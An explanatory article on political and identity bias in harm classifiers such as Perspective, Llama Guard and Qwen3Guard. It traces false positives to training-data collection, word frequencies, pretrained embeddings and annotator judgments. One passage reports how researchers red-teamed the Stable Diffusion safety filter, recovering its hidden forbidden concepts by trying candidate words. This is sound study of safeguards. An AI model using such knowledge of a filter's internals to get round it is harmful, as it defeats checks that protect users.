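# Political and identity bias in harm classifiers

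## What harm classifiers do and what counts as bias in them

A harm classifier is a model that scores text or images for one or more kinds of harm, such as toxicity, hate or violence. Social platforms use the scores to decide which posts to remove, AI companies use them to block requests and answers, and people who assemble training data use them to discard documents. The score of a harmless text can depend heavily on whom it mentions. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes an early test of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. The sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and replacing "Black woman" with "French man" lowered the score to 3%.

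Association bias is a change in the harm score that comes from the mention of a group, person or topic while the harm in the content stays the same. It can come from identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017 in which "I am a woman" had twice the toxicity score of "I am a man", though neither sentence insults anyone. "Man" names a group too, so the test compares one group with another. A politician's name or the mention of a protest can also change the score. Association bias is easy to confuse with two other things that make a classifier flag political or identity-related content more often: a real difference in how much of that content is abusive, and a deliberate rule against it.

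### From content to decision

Most classifiers turn the content into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents a text or image, so that items the model treats as similar lie close together. A final layer then turns the embedding into a score. In the simplest case the calculation is

score = σ(w · e + b)

where e is the embedding, w a list of weights fitted to labelled examples, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, the score above which it flags content.

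This calculation handles identity terms like any other words. Adding "Black woman" to a sentence changes its embedding, and the score rises if training examples with similar embeddings were mostly labeled "toxic".

Whether a skewed score has consequences depends on the threshold. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, rejects comments with a Perspective score above 0.8 unless the site sets another figure. Both of AlgorithmWatch's sentences would get through. But when a harmless comment starts 29 points higher, a sharp word is more likely to push it over the threshold. Some harmless sentences scored above 0.8 as written. Fortune (2017) reported a finding by the tech site Engadget that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%.

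Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised these scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five such comments are toxic, though the scores look like probabilities and people often read them that way. The scores do not measure severity either. Many researchers set the cutoff for toxicity at 0.7 or some other ad hoc figure, often without reporting it.

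A harm classifier can over-moderate, by flagging harmless content, or under-moderate, by failing to flag harmful content. Over-moderation is usually measured by the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items that a classifier flags. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14 of the 532 harmless prompts, an FPR of 2.6%, and missed 58 of the 133 harmful ones, or 43.6%. Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging content catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content.

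### The main designs

Perspective is a toxicity scorer, the oldest type of harm classifier still in wide use. Jigsaw launched it in 2017. Under the definition in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Perspective also scores threats, insults, profanity and identity attacks separately. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, but studies often use a score for one as if it measured the other. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, is trained on data from Jigsaw's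 public competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after Perspective closes. OpenAI's free moderation service scores text against thirteen categories of its own.

Embedding-similarity filters dispense with the final trained layer. They rely on a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which places images and captions in one shared embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The filter measures how closely two embeddings u and v point the same way by their cosine similarity,

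cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how the filter in one popular image generator does this. It computes the CLIP embedding of each finished image and compares it with the stored embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts, each with its own threshold. If the image exceeds any of them, the user sees a black square. (Closeness to one of three further concepts, all depictions of children, makes the 17 thresholds stricter.) The developers had published only the embeddings, but Rando and colleagues recovered the words by trying out candidates, and every one of the 17 was sexual. Building such a filter takes a few phrases and no collection of harmful images, which is convenient, but whatever associations CLIP picked up from the web come with it.

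A single phrase poorly represents a concept as varied as violence, so a system can instead use many concept prototypes, each an embedding learned to represent one typical form of the concept. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts per harmful concept, each with a twin that left the concept out, and generated four images from every prompt. They subtracted the CLIP embeddings of the twins from those of the originals, sorted the differences into 16 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Their system compares a user's prompt with the prototypes and, if one is close enough, steers the image generator away from it. It therefore makes the same kind of decision as a classifier, but without showing anyone a flag. The paper treats bloodshed, gunfights and riots as distinct forms of violence, and a prompt about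 a peaceful protest is most likely to be wrongly matched with riots.

AI products rely mostly on guard models such as Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. These are language models trained to label the inputs and outputs of AI systems as safe or unsafe. The guard receives a list of harm categories along with the text, and writes its verdict in words. Chu and colleagues derive a harm score from the probability p that the model gives its first word. The score is p if that word is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe; on the Taiwanese prompts, strict mode tripled the FPR. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets the customer supply the policy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026),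 for instance, used a prompt asking whether a citizen's opinion hid instructions meant to manipulate a model.

Large platforms have begun to hand moderation to general language models. In June 2026, AI already did about half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the systems wrongly removed posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). That average doesn't show which users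 the remaining mistakes affect. Outside Meta, *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that general models often misflag benign comments, including many with no offensive words, so offensive vocabulary can't fully explain the errors.

Several of these designs are also used out of public view as pretraining filters, which are word lists or classifiers that remove documents or images before a model is trained on them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four such filters, including a list of sexual vocabulary used to discard any text containing a listed term, and a small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering with Perspective itself. Errors at this stage draw few complaints because nobody appeals the removal of a training document.

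### Association, real difference and rule

Stranisci and colleagues also counted how often Llama Guard flagged sentences from the web that mention different groups. Among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already caught, it flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Some of this gap may well be bias. But web text that mentions transgender people may also contain more sexual advertising, which Llama Guard is supposed to flag. If so, that text breaks the policy more often, and even a perfect classifier would flag it more often.

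A classifier can also become biased by learning a real pattern in its training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that when Jigsaw's team audited Perspective's training data, they found that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were labeled "toxic". *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* adds that these labels were mostly correct in context. The people who wrote "gay" in those comments often meant it as an insult. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity even when people used it to describe themselves, so "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early evaluations.

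Treating a word as evidence of abuse because it usually accompanies abuse may lower a classifier's average error, but it makes the classifier more likely to flag harmless comments that contain the word. The word also becomes less reliable evidence when the classifier is used on a forum where people apply the word to themselves. The definition of association bias used here therefore counts the effect as bias even where it improves overall accuracy.

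A deliberate rule is a different case, because the developer wanted the flags it produces. One of the nine categories in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) is "Politically Sensitive Topics". Its written definition is much narrower than its name suggests. It covers deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this risks deceiving the public or causing social harm.

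On the team's own Chinese test set of political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode reached an F1 score of 88.6 out of 100 (F1 combines how much harm a model catches with what share of its flags are right). The best of seven guard models from other developers scored 48.3, and the other six scored below 20. These models probably scored lower because their developers never adopted the rule. Weak Chinese does not explain the gap, since one of the six, WildGuard, scored 82.0 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test but 17.8 on the political one.

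A difference in flag rates reveals little about its cause. In an invented example, a classifier flags 10.8% of 1,000 posts on everyday subjects and 19.6% of 1,000 posts on politics. The table gives three ways the 19.6% rate could arise.

| Posts (1,000 in each row) | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Flag rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects | 100 | 90 | 18 of 900 | 10.8% | 2.0% |
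| Politics, real difference | 200 | 180 | 16 of 800 | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| Politics, association bias | 100 | 90 | 106 of 900 | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| Politics, deliberate rule | 100 | 90 | 106 of 900 | 19.6% | 11.8% |

The FPR identifies the case where the difference is real, because a harmless political post in that case is no more likely to be flagged than a harmless post about cooking. It does not distinguish association bias from a rule, at least when the labels come from the same general idea of harm. Suppose the rule forbids 90 of the 900 harmless posts and the classifier flags all 90. Relabeling those posts as violations leaves 16 false positives among 810 posts, or 2.0% again. With association bias, no written rule would account for the excess false positives. The rule may still be bad, but the people who wrote it are then responsible.

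False positive rates also have weaknesses. They depend on accurate labels, and *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, found in its error analysis that a notable portion of apparent false positives were items the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe. They also depend on how close harmless posts come to the classifier's threshold. If harmless political posts are angrier on average than harmless posts about cooking, more of them will cross the threshold even when the word "election" adds nothing to the score.

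Paired sentences avoid this problem because they differ only in one term, so the comparison doesn't depend on how often abuse accompanies a topic in the world. Rando and colleagues ran a similar test with images. They asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. Fifteen images is a small sample, and changing the name changes more of the picture than the face. But all the filter's concepts were sexual, so a rule against politicians cannot be the cause, and the best explanation is an association between Trump and sexual content.

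Qwen3Guard's verdicts on politics are harder to classify. Chu and colleagues examined 21 of its false positives on the Taiwanese prompts, and 18 concerned politics. One prompt asked the model to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The written rule does not cover this request because it involves no false information. The training labels may have followed a broader rule than the written definition. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate certain words with unsafe prompts. The Qwen Team generated training prompts from keywords chosen for each category, though it paired unsafe prompts with similar-looking safe ones to keep the model from relying on incidental words. The verdicts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

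## How training data turn identity and political words into signs of harm

Jigsaw's early models treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity because the word was overrepresented among the toxic comments in one collection. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and traced the false alarms to word frequencies. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. These two figures and the share of comments that are toxic are enough to calculate how strongly a classifier trained on these data should associate the word with toxicity.

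### From word frequencies to weights

Take a classifier that checks only whether a comment contains a word w. By Bayes' rule,

P(toxic | w) / P(non-toxic | w) = [P(toxic) / P(non-toxic)] × [P(w | toxic) / P(w | non-toxic)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds of toxicity before the classifier looks at the comment. The second compares how often the word occurs in toxic and in harmless comments. Logarithms turn the product into a sum,

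b + log[P(w | toxic) / P(w | non-toxic)]

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, and σ turns the sum into a score. The log ratio is the word's weight. It is zero for a word that is equally common in both classes and positive for a word that toxic comments use more.

In the test set that Dixon and colleagues drew from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic, or 960 out of every 10,000. "Gay" occurs in 50 of every 10,000 comments, 29 of them toxic and 21 harmless. So 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, six times the overall rate. (The 58% could really be anywhere from about 48% to 67%, because the published share of toxic comments containing "gay", 3%, is rounded.) The word is about thirteen times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and the logarithm of that ratio gives a weight of 2.5.

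A classifier learns nearly the same weight from its training data, without anyone calculating it. Logistic regression, the simplest method, raises a word's weight after each toxic comment that contains it and lowers the weight after each harmless one, in proportion to its error on that comment. These adjustments cancel out once the average score of comments containing the word equals the share of them that are toxic. For "gay" that average is 58%, and a lower average would fit the training data less well.

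Dixon and colleagues compiled a list of 51 identity terms and published frequencies for 13 of them. The last two columns of the table show the results of the calculation above for their figures.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 2.5 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 2.2 |
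| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 1.8 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 1.1 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | 0.8 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 0.8 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 0.3 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% | 0.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 0.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.0 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | −0.1 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | −0.4 |
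| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | −1.2 |

Some of these rows are based on very few comments. The training set had roughly 12,300 toxic comments, so "gay" appeared in about 370 of them, "transgender" in about five and "bisexual" in about one. The negative weight for "bisexual" could easily be due to chance.

Real classifiers use the whole comment. If "gay" usually appears with an insult, a classifier can shift part of the weight from "gay" to the insult. A neural network can also learn that the word is a sign of toxicity in one phrase and harmless in another. But the networks that Dixon and colleagues trained had only about 270 harmless comments with "gay" to learn this from. The researchers argue that, with too few such examples, nothing in training penalises a network for treating the word itself as toxic. Length probably added to the bias, because toxic comments tended to be short, and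 so are sentences in which people say who they are.

### The early Perspective scores

Lucy Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about Jigsaw's work, lists scores from a model trained on the unadjusted data. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

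The weights in the table nearly reproduce the first of these scores. The starting value b is −2.2, "gay" adds 2.5 and "lesbian" adds 1.1, which makes 1.4, and σ turns 1.4 into 0.80. The match is partly luck, since the same sum for the sentence about Muslims gives about 0.23, half of what the model gave it. Either other words in that sentence raised the score, or the network gave "Muslim" more weight than its frequency justified. Dixon and colleagues do describe their original model as overfitted, meaning that it followed quirks of its training examples too closely.

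The public service similarly scored "I am a man" at 20% and "I am a gay black woman" at 87%, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Incident 13*.

All these scores are now historical. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. They cite a check in which a later version reclassified about 10,000 prompts in a well-known test set from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The service still runs, but Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February 2026, and nobody will be able to score the old sentences again after it closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so researchers can keep studying it.

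### How collection creates the imbalance

The frequencies in a training set depend on how people gathered it, and few datasets of abuse resemble ordinary conversation, because abuse is rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, one of the most used, contains about 5,700 abusive tweets. To find that many by random sampling, they would have had to label between 190,000 and 5.7 million tweets. They needed only about 16,000 because they searched for words likely to accompany abuse.

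The search also determined the tweets' topics. Many discussed whether women should commentate on football, often in sexist terms, and few harmless tweets in the set mentioned sport. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abuse. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, nearly all of the top ten were swear words and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the list began with "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

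Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on these data and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of the tweets as abusive, though at most 5% of the 500 were. Its false positive rate was therefore at least 68% on a topic with no inherent connection to abuse.

Other datasets also linked names and groups to abuse. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words most predictive of abuse because antisemitic posts claimed that Jews control the American media. In another, collected from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic first names such as Nahid correlated with abuse. The search terms used to collect posts can also create correlations between political words and abuse labels. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" correlated with abuse,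 while "gamergate", the name of a harassment campaign against women in the games industry, correlated with its absence.

Having few authors in a dataset can have the same effect as having few topics. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's usual subjects and phrasing.

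In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) tested how collecting tweets by keyword affects the way classifiers treat sentences about women. They trained the same networks on about 18,000 keyword-collected tweets from Waseem and Hovy's work, a third of them sexist, and on 60,000 tweets that other researchers had sampled more systematically. Then they tested the networks on 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "You are a good woman" and "You are a good man". The networks trained on the keyword data were between 14 and 37 percentage points more likely to flag a harmless sentence about women than one about men. With the systematic data, the gap was never above 5 points. The method of collection may not explain the whole difference, because the second dataset was labelled for abuse in general, and Park and colleagues also credit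 its larger size and class balance.

### Drawing on one political camp

A dataset's non-toxic examples can distort the ratio P(w | toxic) / P(w | non-toxic) even if its abusive examples are fine. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) tested this with political tweets in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*. They started with 15,567 hand-labelled German tweets, 5,147 of them offensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced a third, two thirds or all of the harmless ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a neutral sample.

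To find each political network, the researchers picked seven accounts, including those of politicians, party youth organisations and extremist groups, and looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven. They added accounts that these users often retweeted. They also matched the mix of topics to that of the original tweets, so that the versions would differ more in political camp than in subject.

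When all the harmless tweets were replaced, the classifiers trained on neutral data reached an F1 score of 84.8%, those trained on left-wing data 83.1% and those trained on right-wing data 78.7%. The classifiers trained on right-wing data already scored lower than the others when only a third of the tweets had been replaced.

These averages do not establish which camp's data damage a classifier more. Wich and colleagues labeled every tweet from a network harmless because it was still online, so the harmless class probably contains some hate speech. They also tested each classifier on tweets from its own political pool. The right-wing result may therefore only mean that the right-wing tweets looked more like the offensive ones, and Wich and colleagues concede that right-wing hate may be overrepresented among the offensive tweets.

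One tweet criticized Merkel by saying that she would have been history long ago if the people could elect the chancellor directly. Its human label was "non-offensive". The right-wing classifier scored it 0.10, the neutral one 0.35 and the left-wing one 0.96. The word "Kanzler" (chancellor) never occurred in the left-wing version's harmless tweets, so the denominator of its ratio was zero. "Merkel" mattered more. A method that divides a prediction among the words of a text attributed 0.31 of the left-wing classifier's score to her name, compared with 0.16 for the neutral classifier and 0.04 for the right-wing one, whose harmless tweets mentioned her often.

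A classifier can also score offensive tweets too low. The right-wing classifier gave only 0.09 to an offensive tweet mocking "Gutmenschen", a sneering term for do-gooders, while the other two classifiers scored it above 0.5. Two examples are too few to establish how common such errors are, but they show that a classifier can pick up a political slant from harmless tweets alone. Annotators are a separate source of error, since their judgments can penalise particular dialects.

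### The same pattern in image data

People who build image datasets also have to search for harmful images, and they now do much of this with CLIP. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) searched 238 million images, most of them from the web, for examples of 55 kinds of harm. It used two language models to write more than 8,480 phrases describing these harms. CLIP then compared each image that passed basic quality checks with all the phrases, and the dataset kept those whose best match had a cosine similarity above 0.3.

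One of the 55 classes is "Campaign Materials", which the taxonomy places under "Influence Operations" beside illegitimate surveillance. Its search phrases include "political flyers" and "A photo containing election posters or flyers". Wang and colleagues print eight sample phrases for this class, and only two, on "election propaganda" and "misleading campaign posters", suggest wrongdoing. An ordinary election poster matches most of the others well, so it can enter the collection as a possible example of harm, as tweets about football did.

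The labeling was better than in the Twitter data because the search did not determine the labels. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, which had also helped to write the search phrases, judged the images independently, and Wang and colleagues kept only those on which the two models agreed. About 68% of the image judgments in the training set came out as clearly safe. A guard model trained on this set learns from many harmless images that resemble harmful ones, while Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data had too few examples of that kind.

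The written requests paired with the images are more worrying. For each image, language models were given the matched harm category and wrote four requests a user might make about the image. Two of the four came from prompts designed to draw out harmful intent. Only 15% of the requests in the training set were judged clearly safe. Election posters therefore probably appear in training mostly alongside suspicious requests, and the guard could learn to flag a harmless question about one. The published counts cannot confirm this. They include 5,238 requests under "Campaign Materials" that were not judged clearly safe, but clearly safe requests have no category, so the share of campaign requests that were clearly safe is unknown.

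### What the pretrained parts add

This section has so far traced bias to the labelled data, but most classifiers also contain parts that someone else trained earlier on other text. The European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Bias in algorithms* (2022), for which researchers built three kinds of offensive-speech classifier in each of three languages. The first was a logistic regression on the words in a post, regardless of their order, and it learned only from the labelled posts. The second started from pretrained word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. The third adapted a pretrained language model, which represents a word differently depending on the words around it.

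The researchers tested the English versions on more than 7,300 invented sentences, about half of them offensive. They filled the same templates, such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]", with different identity terms. On average, the three English models flagged 60% of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". The rate was very low for most other groups.

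All three models overreacted to these terms, the word-count model most of all. It also overreacted to mentions of refugees, Nigerians, black people and white people, while the two pretrained models did not. For these groups, pretraining on outside text seems to have reduced the effect of a skew in the labelled posts. But the pretrained word embeddings raised the false positive rate for "Jew". The word-count model gave "I am Jewish" a 9% probability of being offensive, the embedding model gave it 5% and the language model gave it 86%. None of them gave "I am Christian" more than 9%. So a model that takes context into account can still react to a single word. The language model also rated "I am a lesbian" 95% likely to be offensive, and a breakdown by word attributed nearly all of that to "lesbian".

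The groups affected varied by language. In Italian, the models flagged between 66% and 85% of harmless sentences about Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. In German, "refugee" had the highest average error rate. If the errors came from the words' meanings alone, they should have been more similar across languages.

FRA concludes that the embeddings and language models contain bias of their own. This is plausible, but each step in FRA's comparison changed the type of model as well as the pretraining. Park and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping each network fixed and replacing random starting embeddings with pretrained ones. On the keyword tweets, the gap between harmless sentences about women and about men widened in all three networks, in one case from 14 points to 28. On the systematically sampled tweets, it stayed below 5 points either way. Pretrained embeddings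 seem to have amplified a skew that was already in the labels. One likely reason is that they place related words close together, so a weight learned from "women" carries over to "girl".

### Whether a real correlation is worth using

Most comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data were toxic. Someone could reasonably argue that a classifier should use all the evidence it has, and that ignoring a real correlation means missing abuse.

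Flagging every comment that contains "gay" improves accuracy only slightly. The training set had about 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments with the word. If a classifier with no other evidence goes from flagging none of these comments to flagging all of them, it is right about 100 more comments, which raises accuracy over the whole set by less than 0.1 percentage points. But its false positive rate on the harmless comments with the word rises from zero to 100%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this because such comments are so rare.

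Even the small gain from treating "gay" as a sign of harm can disappear when a classifier has better evidence, such as insults. Wiegand and colleagues found that 77% of the abusive comments in an enlarged version of the Wikipedia data contained at least one word from a list of abusive terms. If the same share holds for toxic comments with "gay", and the harmless ones contain no listed word, a classifier that recognises the listed words catches about 285 of the 370 toxic comments without relying on "gay". If it also flags the rest because they contain "gay", it catches the other 85 toxic comments but wrongly flags all 270 harmless ones, which lowers its accuracy.

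The word "gay" would still help predict toxicity. On the same assumptions, about 24% of the comments that contain "gay" but no insult are toxic, compared with about 2% of all comments without an insult. The objection is therefore partly right, because a classifier with accurate probabilities would still score these comments higher. The effect on the harmless ones depends on the threshold and on what happens to flagged comments.

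FRA's English models flagged sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews more readily, and so missed only about 11–20% of the offensive ones, compared with about half of those about most other groups. FRA accepts that flagging virtually every post with the word "Muslim" might be tolerable if well-trained people check each one before acting on it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site where the bias helps, because moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and so publish harmless comments with inflated scores sooner. Both defences rely on human review, so neither applies to a system that removes posts automatically.

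A correlation between a word and a label can also be real in one dataset and useless in others. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words such as "football" from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so the words had helped classification on that dataset. But a classifier trained on the full tweets scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. The topic words also made it flag most tweets about sport.

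This bias harms people who already get the most abuse. The more often abusers use a group's name, the more weight the classifier gives it, and the more likely it is to flag harmless posts by or about members of that group. Abusers can change their wording to avoid detection, but a woman who wants to mention that she is Muslim has to use that word. FRA notes that some abusers write "Juice" for "Jews", and in its own test, adding "love" to the end of "Kill all Europeans" lowered the predicted probability of offence from 73% to 45%.

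## How annotators and category definitions shape the labels

Balancing word frequencies in a dataset does not remove bias if annotators judge equally harmless posts differently. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 100 posts in each dialect are abusive. The annotators label all the abusive posts as offensive, along with 20% of the harmless posts in the first dialect and 5% of those in the second. The first dialect then has 280 offensive labels and the second has 145. A word found in every post of the first dialect and in none of the second gets a weight of log[(280/425) / (720/1,575)], or about 0.37, instead of the zero it would get with correct labels.

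Testing the classifier on new posts doesn't expose the problem if the same annotators label them too. A classifier that copied their labels perfectly would have a measured false positive rate of zero in both dialects.

### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this problem in tweets written in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. They report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless.

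The researchers used two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

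A classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English. But its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because most AAE tweets in that collection were labeled offensive. Tweets counted as inoffensive if crowdworkers had labeled them that way. If the crowdworkers judged AAE too harshly, the actual false positive rate was even higher.

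These figures alone do not show that the annotators were at fault. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may really have contained more insults. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the information given to annotators. Different workers judged the same 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgments per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

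| What annotators were told | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were identical, so the extra information must have changed the judgments. Perhaps annotators realised that a phrase was ordinary in the dialect, in which case many of the original labels were mistakes. But three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In that case the new labels could be too lenient. The results are consistent with both explanations. The choice of question mattered even more than the information about dialect or race. Without that information, annotators said that a tweet could offend someone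 in 42.5% of answers, but that it offended them personally in only 26.9%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether other annotators' labels were less biased. They trained the same simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who mostly wrote in language associated with Black Americans (1.1 million tweets) or with White Americans (14.5 million), drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

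| Who labelled the training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowdworkers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

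The activists had more expertise than the crowdworkers, but the classifier trained on their labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as White-aligned ones. The only significant gap in the other direction across the five datasets was in the first dataset's racism category, where the classifier flagged 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of White-aligned ones.

Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word, either a common sexist insult or a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed, so the frequency of such words explains part of the original result. Other gaps remained. Among tweets with the sexist insult, the classifier in the table's last row labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech, compared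 with 2.7% of the White-aligned ones. They had no independent labels for abuse, and the keyword searches behind the datasets may have over-sampled AAE. Their study therefore measures the combined effect of data collection and annotation, and only the experiment by Sap and colleagues isolates the effect of the annotators.

### Annotators' beliefs and politics

Annotators also disagree along political lines. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

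Participants who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), as did more conservative participants (r = −0.44). These correlations mean that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings and political leaning for about a fifth, though the two probably overlap. Conservatives and people with higher scores for racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but each factor explained less than 1% of the variation.

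A second study, which resembled ordinary annotation more closely, had 173 annotators rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English (AAE) as both more offensive and more racist. Annotators' race did not affect how they rated AAE in either study, although Sap and colleagues had expected it to. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do little on its own to reduce dialect bias.

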